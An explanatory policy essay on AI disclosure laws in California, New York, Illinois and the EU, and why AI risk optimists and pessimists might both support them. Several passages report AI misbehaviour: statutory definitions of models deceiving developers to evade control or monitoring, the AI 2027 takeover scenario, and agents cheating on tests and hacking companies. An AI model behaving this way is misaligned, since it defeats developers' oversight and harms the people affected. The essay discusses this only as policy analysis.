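# Transparency mandates as common ground between AI risk optimists and pessimists

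## The two camps, the missing evidence and the disclosure laws

A transparency mandate, or disclosure rule, is a law that makes AI developers reveal information about their models and safety practices without dictating those practices. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union has related rules in its AI Act. The laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

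Most AI policy divides people by how dangerous they expect the technology to become, but disclosure has supporters both among those who expect AI to stay manageable and among those who fear it could kill billions. Members of the two groups have endorsed it in joint statements. To judge how solid their agreement is, readers need to know what each group believes and what the laws require.

### Optimists and pessimists

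Optimists think that catastrophic risk from AI is low, or that society can manage it without restricting development. Pessimists think advanced AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe unless something constrains its development. These labels describe only views about risk, and many pessimists expect enormous benefits from AI if its development goes well.

The pessimists' best-known recent statement is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, progress speeds up sharply, and companies end up with systems far more capable than humans whose aims nobody has verified. One of its two endings is human extinction. The year in the title was never a firm prediction. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that three of the co-authors wrote with their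 main critics for Asterisk later in 2025, Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2030 for "strong AGI", Thomas Larsen 2033 and Eli Lifland 2035. By strong AGI they meant AI systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, but faster and cheaper.

Those critics were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who had set out the optimists' side in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish AI methods from applications and adoption, arguing that a better model changes little until someone builds a product with it, and the product changes little until people and firms reorganise their work around it. Electric dynamos took nearly 40 years to produce gains visible in productivity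 statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories. For AI, they cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they expect slow deployment to leave time to respond.

Despite their reputations, both sides hold that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values, is unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls can contain a misaligned system, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's capacity to absorb damage and recover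 from it.

Some optimists trust in resilience, but others doubt that AI is very powerful. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat talk of AI catastrophe as more industry hype. Doubts about AI's power have become harder to hold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a year of striking advances in mathematics and coding, in which models also found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

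Other optimists expect powerful AI fairly soon but distrust early government rules. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the White House in 2025, is a prominent example. He worries that legislators will lock in requirements before anyone knows which ones work. Ball sat on the advisory group for the Carnegie report while at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI, which the disclosure laws regulate. Proof that AI is extremely capable would seriously undermine Bender's view but not Ball's.

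### The missing evidence

The dispute persists partly because the systems that pessimists fear do not exist yet, so nobody can test whether a superintelligence would obey. Both sides have to argue from precursors, and the public evidence about those gives surprisingly little basis for choosing between the two views.

Benchmarks are the standard problem sets that researchers use to measure AI progress. In the Asterisk essay, both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the leading developers' technical reports of the time, so high scores would not favour either side. They disagree about how much the scores mean. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as weak evidence about legal practice, because the exam rewards recall of memorised material.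 The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between tests and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats certain tests of AI research skill as real evidence of how close automated research is. Both sides also agreed in 2025 that AI systems would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029, a forecast that has already failed in mathematics.

Better evidence exists, but a few companies hold much of it. Developers know how their unreleased models behave, how much of their research AI now does, and how often a safeguard has failed without consequences. Outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. When California's legislators passed their law, they found that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information.

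Governments therefore face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma: acting too early may entrench policies that do not work, and waiting may leave society exposed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the same dilemma to legislators in its analysis of the state's bill, quoting the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A law can make companies share what they already know with outsiders, though it cannot produce evidence about systems that nobody has built.

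### Publication duties and reporting duties

Disclosure laws impose two kinds of duty. A publication duty requires a developer to publish information, usually by posting a document on its website. A reporting duty requires the developer to give information to a government body in confidence.

Anyone can read a published document, compare it with a rival's and point out contradictions. Developers write with this in mind, and all three state laws let them redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security. A confidential report can include the sensitive details, but then outsiders depend on the agency that receives it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and aggregated incidents. The most telling evidence may therefore reach officials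 but not the researchers and commentators who are arguing about AI risk in public.

### What the four regimes require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two states modeled their laws on it. It covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do when they find them, how they use outside assessors, how they protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how they handle risks from using their models internally. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results with every new model.

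The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

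SB 53 lets companies choose their safety practices, but a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same fine as one that publishes nothing. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees responsible for safety who report dangers or violations.

The reporting duty is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The only category that can cover an event that hurt nobody is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report other near misses, although near misses are the kind of evidence the dispute lacks.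 New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word.

| Regime | Start | Developers publish | Developers report to government | Deadline for incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; risk summaries with each new model | Internal-use risk summaries, normally quarterly, and incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
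| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted yearly audit report | As in California, to the state emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
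| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to address risk | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert the appropriate authority, such as the police.

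The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its current form through amendments that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The act requires large developers to describe their practices "in detail", file ownership statements and pay for the office that oversees them. The office can also write rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements, so New York could widen disclosure without passing another law.

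Illinois added outside auditors through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes the audit requirement as a first for a US state AI law. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see unredacted documents, may have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid based on the result. The requirement addresses a weakness in California's approach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require, but need not test the model.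 Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

John Bailey compares the three state laws in the American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

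The European regime relies more on confidential reporting. The AI Act is binding, and developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply with it. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds the scope of that duty legally uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

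A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe but only $1 million in California, which is 0.002% of its revenue. A large developer that wanted to hide something could treat the state fines as a minor expense, so the state laws depend heavily on reputation and on employees willing to speak up.

Federal law could still override the state laws. Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the proposed Great American AI Act is the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state AI laws.

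### Disclosure and the stricter alternatives

Licensing would require a developer to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. Mandatory outside testing would have independent experts examine the model itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that any private assessors have government approval. A ban would forbid certain systems regardless of test results.

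California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Lawfare, the bill would have required outside audits and a shutdown mechanism, and imposed liability for catastrophic harm. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. A developer in California may release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, as long as its framework allows the release and it publishes an honest summary of the results.

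## The argument that both camps should accept disclosure

A law that requires only disclosure looks too weak to many pessimists and unnecessary to many optimists. Some people in each camp think that both should accept it anyway. They have made the case piecemeal since 2024, and it comes to six premises:

1. Neither camp can settle the dispute about catastrophic risk with the evidence now available.
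2. Frontier developers hold relevant evidence that outsiders lack.
3. A transparency mandate would bring much of that evidence out.
4. The mandate would cost little, whichever camp is right.
5. The evidence would improve later decisions about AI.
6. Disclosure leaves those decisions open.

Anyone who accepts all six premises should prefer a disclosure mandate to none, because it provides useful information with little burden and commits nobody to a further step. A pessimist can accept this conclusion and still think licensing would be better.

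The claims about cost, better decisions and openness are predictions about how a law will work over many years, and each has serious critics. The claims about what developers know, and whether a law can make them disclose it, are easier to check against the record so far.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers know more than outsiders. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner (2024) listed training data, internal test results and risk management practices among the things companies know and policymakers don't. Disclosure might narrow the disagreement without ending it, since this evidence concerns today's models, not the ones pessimists fear most.

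Before the state laws took effect, developers decided for themselves what to publish, and they were not reliable. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests, although it had promised the Biden White House that it would report on all significant new models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that describes a model's testing and results. A law can fix this fairly easily because anyone can see whether a required document exists.

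Getting a company to report bad news is harder, especially when the law leaves out most near misses, as California's does. Published results can also be uninformative. Transformer quotes an independent reviewer who read OpenAI's biological-risk tests for o1-preview and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The reviewer doubted that OpenAI could tell either. So a mandate will probably produce the frameworks and test summaries it lists, but it is much less certain to produce incident reports or clear answers.

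### Four proposals from 2024 to 2026

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, the stricter California bill, and went on disagreeing after Governor Newsom vetoed it. A few weeks after the veto they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. They had found that they shared "deep uncertainty" about how capable AI would become, and they proposed four measures that governments could require or companies could adopt voluntarily:

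- When a developer first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one, it tells the public that the capability exists. It need not explain how it got there, and a federal agency could make the announcement without naming the company.
- Developers publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does with its "constitution" and OpenAI with its "model spec". Users can then tell unintended behaviour from intended behaviour.
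- Developers publish their safety cases, meaning their reasons for believing that a model will pursue its intended goals or at least will not cause a catastrophe. They may redact sensitive material. Regulators do not approve the documents, but outside scientists can criticise them.
- The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, with the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point.

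The measure on new capabilities goes further than SB 53, the law California later passed. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish test results until they release a model, so the public could learn of a major capability months after the company did. Pessimists especially care about this delay because they expect the most dangerous systems to appear inside companies first.

The following summer, the frontier developer Anthropic proposed a law covering only the largest developers. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each company would publish its safety framework, certify that it was following the framework, and publish a system card with every model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, which would also help whistleblowers because existing laws protect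 employees who report lawbreaking.

Anthropic acknowledged that people disagree about whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and argued that disclosure would help policymakers judge whether they need further regulation. It added that companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models become more powerful, and that a legal duty would prevent this. Anthropic already published most of what it was proposing to require, so the law would have changed little for it while binding its competitors. Its support is decent evidence that a large developer can accept such a rule, but it gives little reason to think the rule would reveal anything a company wanted to hide.

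Later in 2025, the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

The co-authors asked for more than Anthropic did. They agreed that governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate systems during and at the end of training, and that outside safety researchers should have legal protection. They also wanted governments to hire people with the technical skill to follow the industry.

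The *AI 2027* team expects an "intelligence explosion", a burst of progress once AI systems take over AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks, such as a shortage of real-world data, to slow it down. But they all think that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about capabilities, control methods and safety incidents should reach the public quickly. They consider this disclosure worthwhile even if no intelligence explosion happens.

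The failed search for disagreements both helps and hurts the case for disclosure. It confirms that present evidence cannot settle the dispute, since that evidence is consistent with both views. But if the two camps also expect much the same events over the next few years, reports about those events will not favour either side. Disclosure would have to cover things they predict differently, such as how much automated research speeds up progress. The co-authors knew this and said they were working on measurements that could distinguish the two futures early.

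The most developed version of the argument is the work of two lawyers at the research institute LawAI, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their case has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
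- Its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain.
- A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money on it. They worry about slowing innovation, but consider the expense to taxpayers trivial compared with the stakes. They want publication and reporting duties, followed by independent audits. To show how light the burden can be, they cite a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

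Fewer people will accept these assumptions than accept the six premises. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will deny that transformation within ten years is possible, and someone convinced that superintelligence would be fatal will reject the assumption of profound uncertainty. A libertarian may balk at the idea that oversight is inevitable. None of them has to accept these assumptions to think a cheap disclosure rule is better than nothing.

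### What each camp hopes to gain

Optimists who support disclosure mostly want to prevent bad laws. Ball and Kokotajlo warned that a misinformed public could pass "clueless laws" that do more harm than good. The danger is greatest just after a frightening event, when voters demand action and nobody in government can tell a serious failure from an embarrassing one. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the optionality argument, suggested that AI companies themselves might then prefer a government that can respond competently and narrowly.

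Sceptics about AI's power have a different motive for supporting disclosure: honest test results can show that a company's sales claims are exaggerated. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who usually gives little weight to AI safety concerns, told the Senate that independent oversight was vital given how much money was at stake, as Transformer reported.

Pessimists want to be warned of dangerous capabilities. If a company finds that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, they want it reported at once to biosecurity experts and officials, who can then strengthen other defences. They also want to check whether companies keep their promises. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told Transformer that companies were likely to break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became highly dangerous within a few years. She feared they would not have time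 to prepare adequate safeguards.

Many pessimists also hope that disclosure will lead to stronger rules. In *What is California's AI safety law*, the Brookings Institution describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building the evidence base for future regulation. An optimist may support the same law hoping the evidence will show that such regulation is unnecessary.

Ball and Kokotajlo also gave a reason that doesn't depend on forecasts, which is that people have a democratic right to know what goals companies are training powerful systems to follow. They thought republican government would be incompatible with a few companies and senior officials possessing world-changing systems that nobody else knew about. This argument applies whether the systems turn out to be safe or dangerous, so it is the reason for disclosure that new evidence is least likely to weaken.

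### What kind of agreement this is

People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, called this an incompletely theorised agreement. The parties accept a particular result, and usually a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on a deeper theory to justify it. Sunstein's examples include laws protecting endangered species. Some supporters believe humans have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure species might yield a medicine.

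He also describes how the United States Sentencing Commission wrote its guidelines for judges. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to deterrence. The commission gave up on a general theory of punishment and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

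Sunstein thinks such agreements help divided societies because people who lose an argument lose "a decision, but not the world". They don't have to give up their beliefs, and they may win next time. He adds that agreement doesn't make a decision right. For example, a ban on working before the age of twenty would be a bad law even if everyone agreed on what it meant.

In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement into AI policy, hoping to reconcile researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with its long-term dangers. They recommend such an agreement when people cannot resolve their disagreement soon and share an urgent practical problem. Arnold and Toner made a similar appeal to "doomers" and "ethicists" in 2024, proposing audits, incident tracking and disclosure as measures that each group could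 support for its own reasons.

Those groups broadly agreed that AI needed regulating, which made them easier to bring together than optimists and pessimists. The optimists' dispute with the pessimists is hard to resolve soon, but an optimist who expects AI to spread gradually over decades may not see it as urgent. Winter and Bullock's best reply is that a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure ways of handling sensitive information, so even a modest chance of rapid progress is a reason to start preparing now.

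Two other kinds of agreement look similar but behave differently when circumstances change. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) considered how a society with many religions and philosophies could remain stable. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing worldviews endorse the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons drawn from their own worldview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council, which affirmed a right to religious freedom on Catholic grounds in 1965. An atheist might defend the same right on very different grounds.

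Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, or truce. Two hostile states may keep a treaty while it suits both, but each will break it if conditions change and it can gain by doing so. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both held that a ruler should suppress false religion. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but either would have ended toleration once it became dominant. Rawls therefore asked whether people would keep supporting the arrangement if their own side became powerful enough to do without it.

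Pessimists would probably keep disclosure laws even if they controlled Congress. They would want much stricter rules, but a licensing office would need the same information that disclosure laws produce. Optimists would divide: those who share Ball and Kokotajlo's democratic argument would still want disclosure after their side had won, while those who accepted it only to avoid a stricter law would have no reason to keep it once that law was no longer a threat.

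Some supporters openly offer disclosure as a truce. Winter and Bullock tell readers who favour a moratorium or prohibition that neither has a realistic chance of passing soon in the United States or Europe. They advise them to support disclosure in the meantime and keep campaigning for the measure they prefer. That may be sensible advice, but people who take it will support disclosure only as a second choice.

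The six premises support an incompletely theorised agreement. They give both camps the same narrow reason to act, that evidence is worth having before an expensive decision, and they don't depend on how dangerous AI is. They don't amount to an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, because that requires principles people hold as a matter of justice, and the premises recommend disclosure because it is useful while the question of AI's danger remains open. Someone who decides that the question is settled loses that reason, even if the balance of power has barely changed.

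Stix and Maas warn that people who avoid discussing their deeper differences may not notice where their agreement ends, and that it can break down suddenly when a new question arises. They also warn that people may think they agree on a policy when they share only a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development". "Transparency" could easily become such a principle, since few people will say they oppose it.

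The agreement is concrete on published safety frameworks, at least. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on them that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and to international rules. Support for outside checks is less settled. The Asterisk co-authors want independent auditors to examine systems during training, but under Anthropic's 2025 proposal companies would have certified their own compliance.

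### People who are already certain

Evidence helps someone decide only if it could change the decision. Some influential people are sure that AI needs no new rules, and others are sure that governments must ban superintelligence. Neither group has much use for more information about which camp is right.

Defenders of "permissionless innovation" believe that people should be free to build and sell new technology without prior approval, and that governments should deal with harms under existing law as they arise. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, is among the best known. In *AI at a Crossroads*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with an American "try-first" one, which he credited with making the United States the leader in digital technology. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, arguing that state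 officials lack the necessary technical expertise and access to classified intelligence, and that one or two large states should not set policy for the whole country.

Thierer (2025) offered a rival account of how lawmakers should learn, recommending a pause on regulation in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws that year, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

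During a pause of this kind, lawmakers would see which products people adopt and which harms become public, but not what companies keep to themselves, which is the evidence most relevant to catastrophic risk. If the pause is meant for learning, there is a good case for requiring disclosure while it lasts. Thierer himself told Congress that new federal "light-touch" rules could include transparency requirements. He objects mainly to who makes the rules and how many there are.

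A stricter libertarian would oppose even a federal disclosure law. Winter and Bullock reply that this position assumes AI will never become very dangerous. Almost nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, so a person who opposes all new rules for AI must be confident that it won't become comparably powerful. The comparison shows that the libertarian is relying on a forecast, just as the pessimist is, though it doesn't show that the libertarian's forecast is wrong.

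Winter and Bullock are less persuasive about the fear that a government with more information and staff will find reasons to use them, which they compare to the worry that a person holding a hammer will start to imagine nails. They answer that elected politicians can supervise the regulators, and that gathering information gives officials little power to abuse. But many libertarians distrust the politicians as much as the regulators. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country in 2025, and someone who thinks most of them are misguided will not be reassured that elected legislators remain in charge.

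Bullock did not try to persuade readers who were certain that advanced AI is hype, but they may have the easiest reason to support disclosure. If companies are exaggerating, their internal results should show it, and a law against false statements would make exaggerating riskier.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026), by contrast, holds that the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe, and links this to calls for an international agreement to prohibit it. For advocates of a ban, gathering more evidence before acting is dangerous, because the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

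In September 2026, the lead sponsors of the state laws called reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Those incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control their current models, but they do not show what a superhuman system would do. An optimist can read them as ordinary security failures that companies and governments can fix.

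Winter and Bullock give two reasons for doubting that a small chance of extinction justifies a ban. They argue that restrictions in democracies would leave authoritarian states free to continue, and that powerful AI might prevent a disaster such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. An international agreement is meant to address the first objection, but it can do so only if authoritarian states sign and obey it. The second objection depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe compared with preventing one, which is what the camps disagree about.

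A better reply is that legislators and voters decide policy, and many of them are not certain. The claim that present evidence cannot settle the dispute requires only that neither camp can convince the other, or a government, with what is public now. A ban advocate who is sure AI is dangerous and a libertarian who is sure it is safe both have to persuade officials who are unsure, and both could use the developers' records to do so. But they would be supporting disclosure to change other people's minds, and might lose interest if the records helped their opponents.

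Advocates of a ban have a further reason to oppose even an inexpensive and informative disclosure law if it would forestall stronger regulation. Stix and Maas note that a hasty agreement on one policy can end discussion before people reach a better one. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law may feel that it has dealt with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Governor Newsom himself as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and Georgetown University's Massive Data Institute asks whether such mandates will become a ceiling that pacifies critics and protects the status quo.

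## What "no regrets" means and whether disclosure qualifies

People who say that disclosure is worth having whichever camp is right are describing a "no regrets" policy. The phrase comes from climate policy. *No Regrets Options*, part of a 2001 assessment by the United Nations' climate panel (IPCC), defines these options as ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at a negative net cost. Insulating a house qualifies if the owner saves more on heating than the insulation cost.

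Climate economists conventionally leave the benefits of slower warming out of this calculation and count only other gains, such as cheaper energy and cleaner air. A no-regrets option is therefore worth taking even if warming proves mild. A glossary from NAB, Vanuatu's climate advisory board, describes such options as "measures worth doing anyway".

By the same standard, the benefits of a disclosure law would have to exceed its costs even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. The law might meet that standard by exposing exaggerated sales claims, or by keeping legislators from passing a badly designed law after a frightening incident. Both benefits are plausible, but they are much harder to measure in money than a heating bill.

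Economists also disagreed about whether no-regrets options existed. Those who studied particular industries mostly assumed that firms wasted energy, and sometimes found measures that saved more than they cost. Those who modelled whole economies assumed that firms were already efficient, so any cut in emissions had to cost something. The IPCC concluded that such options require some failure in markets or institutions, and gave lack of information as one example. AI developers' late and missing test reports suggest this kind of failure. Someone who thinks customers and investors already get the information they need will see a mandate as an expense with no benefit.

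### Three readings and a worked example

When a government has to choose between policies, "no regrets" can mean three things:

- Dominance: the policy turns out at least as well as every alternative in every possible world.
- Smallest worst-case regret: regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy for the world that proves actual. The government finds each policy's largest possible regret and picks the policy for which that figure is smallest.
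- Best expected result: the government multiplies the loss in each world by that world's probability, adds up the results and picks the policy with the lowest total.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose AI's risks turn out to be either mild or severe. Under light rules, society loses 0 in the mild world and 100 in the severe one. Under strict rules, it loses 10 in the mild world, where the rules hold back useful technology for no benefit, and 20 in the severe world, where they prevent most of the harm. The government can also require disclosure first, at a loss of 0.5, and then adopt whichever rules the evidence supports.

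Light rules are the best policy in the mild world, with a loss of 0, and strict rules are the best in the severe world, with a loss of 20. A policy's regret in each world is its loss there minus the best policy's loss.

| Policy | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Strict rules | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
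| Disclosure, signal always right | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Disclosure, signal right 80% of the time | 2.5 | 36.5 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

With a perfect signal, the government always chooses the right rules and regrets only the 0.5 it spent on finding out. If the signal is right 80% of the time, the government in a severe world adopts strict rules four times in five and light rules once in five. The average loss is 0.5 + (0.8 × 20) + (0.2 × 100) = 36.5, which is 16.5 more than the loss from strict rules alone. In a mild world, the average loss is 0.5 + (0.8 × 0) + (0.2 × 10) = 2.5.

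Disclosure fails the dominance test even when the signal is perfect, because a government that guessed correctly would have avoided the 0.5. Its worst-case regret is far lower than that of either alternative if the signal is perfect, but higher than that of strict rules if the signal is right only 80% of the time. The two are equal at about 88%. These figures are averages, and a government that is falsely reassured in a severe world has a regret of 80.5.

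Missing a danger means a loss of 80, while a false alarm means a loss of 10. Disclosure therefore most needs to reveal bad news, which is also what companies have the most reason to hide.

The expected loss under each policy depends on how likely the severe world is, which the camps dispute. If its probability is 10%, the expected loss is 10 under light rules, 11 under strict rules and 5.9 under disclosure with the 80% signal. At 50%, strict rules have the lowest expected loss, 15, compared with 19.5 for disclosure, because a government that relies on the signal will sometimes relax the rules when it shouldn't.

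An optimist might object that strict rules would do far more harm than 10 in a mild world, since they could delay medicines and economic growth. If the figure is 100, the worst regret is 100 for strict rules, 80 for light rules and 20.5 for disclosure with the 80% signal. So the more harm someone expects from unnecessary regulation, the better disclosure looks compared with strict rules.

The example's most important omission is the harm that happens while a company runs and reports tests, officials interpret the reports, and a legislature passes a law. If this delay adds more than 9.5 to the loss in a severe world, strict rules from the start have the smaller worst regret, even when the signal is perfect. If a catastrophe arrives suddenly, as some people expect, nearly everything could be lost because of the delay.

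The example also treats disclosure and strict rules as alternatives, though a licensing law could require both. It also assumes that officials follow the evidence.

### What compliance costs

Estimates of what disclosure costs companies are rough. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable.

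Those estimates are for an early, stricter bill that included third-party audits and a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties. Even at $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate would come to $2.8 million, or less than 0.6% of revenue for a company at that threshold.

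Officials estimated that the reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would take 5,000 hours a year in total, as Rinehart reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). That is about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to comply. Three trade associations called the official estimate much too low. Winter and Bullock's estimate of one email every few months leaves out the work of preparing its contents. However, official estimates of paperwork are unreliable in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

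The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European rules before legislators had agreed on them. It assumed that five additional employees would spend at least three months testing each model, and added the cost of outside evaluation, documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the share was 1.34%. The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules, and its estimate was based on a draft article instead of the later Code of Practice. But the draft required more than disclosure, so the figures are more likely to overstate the cost of disclosure than to understate it.

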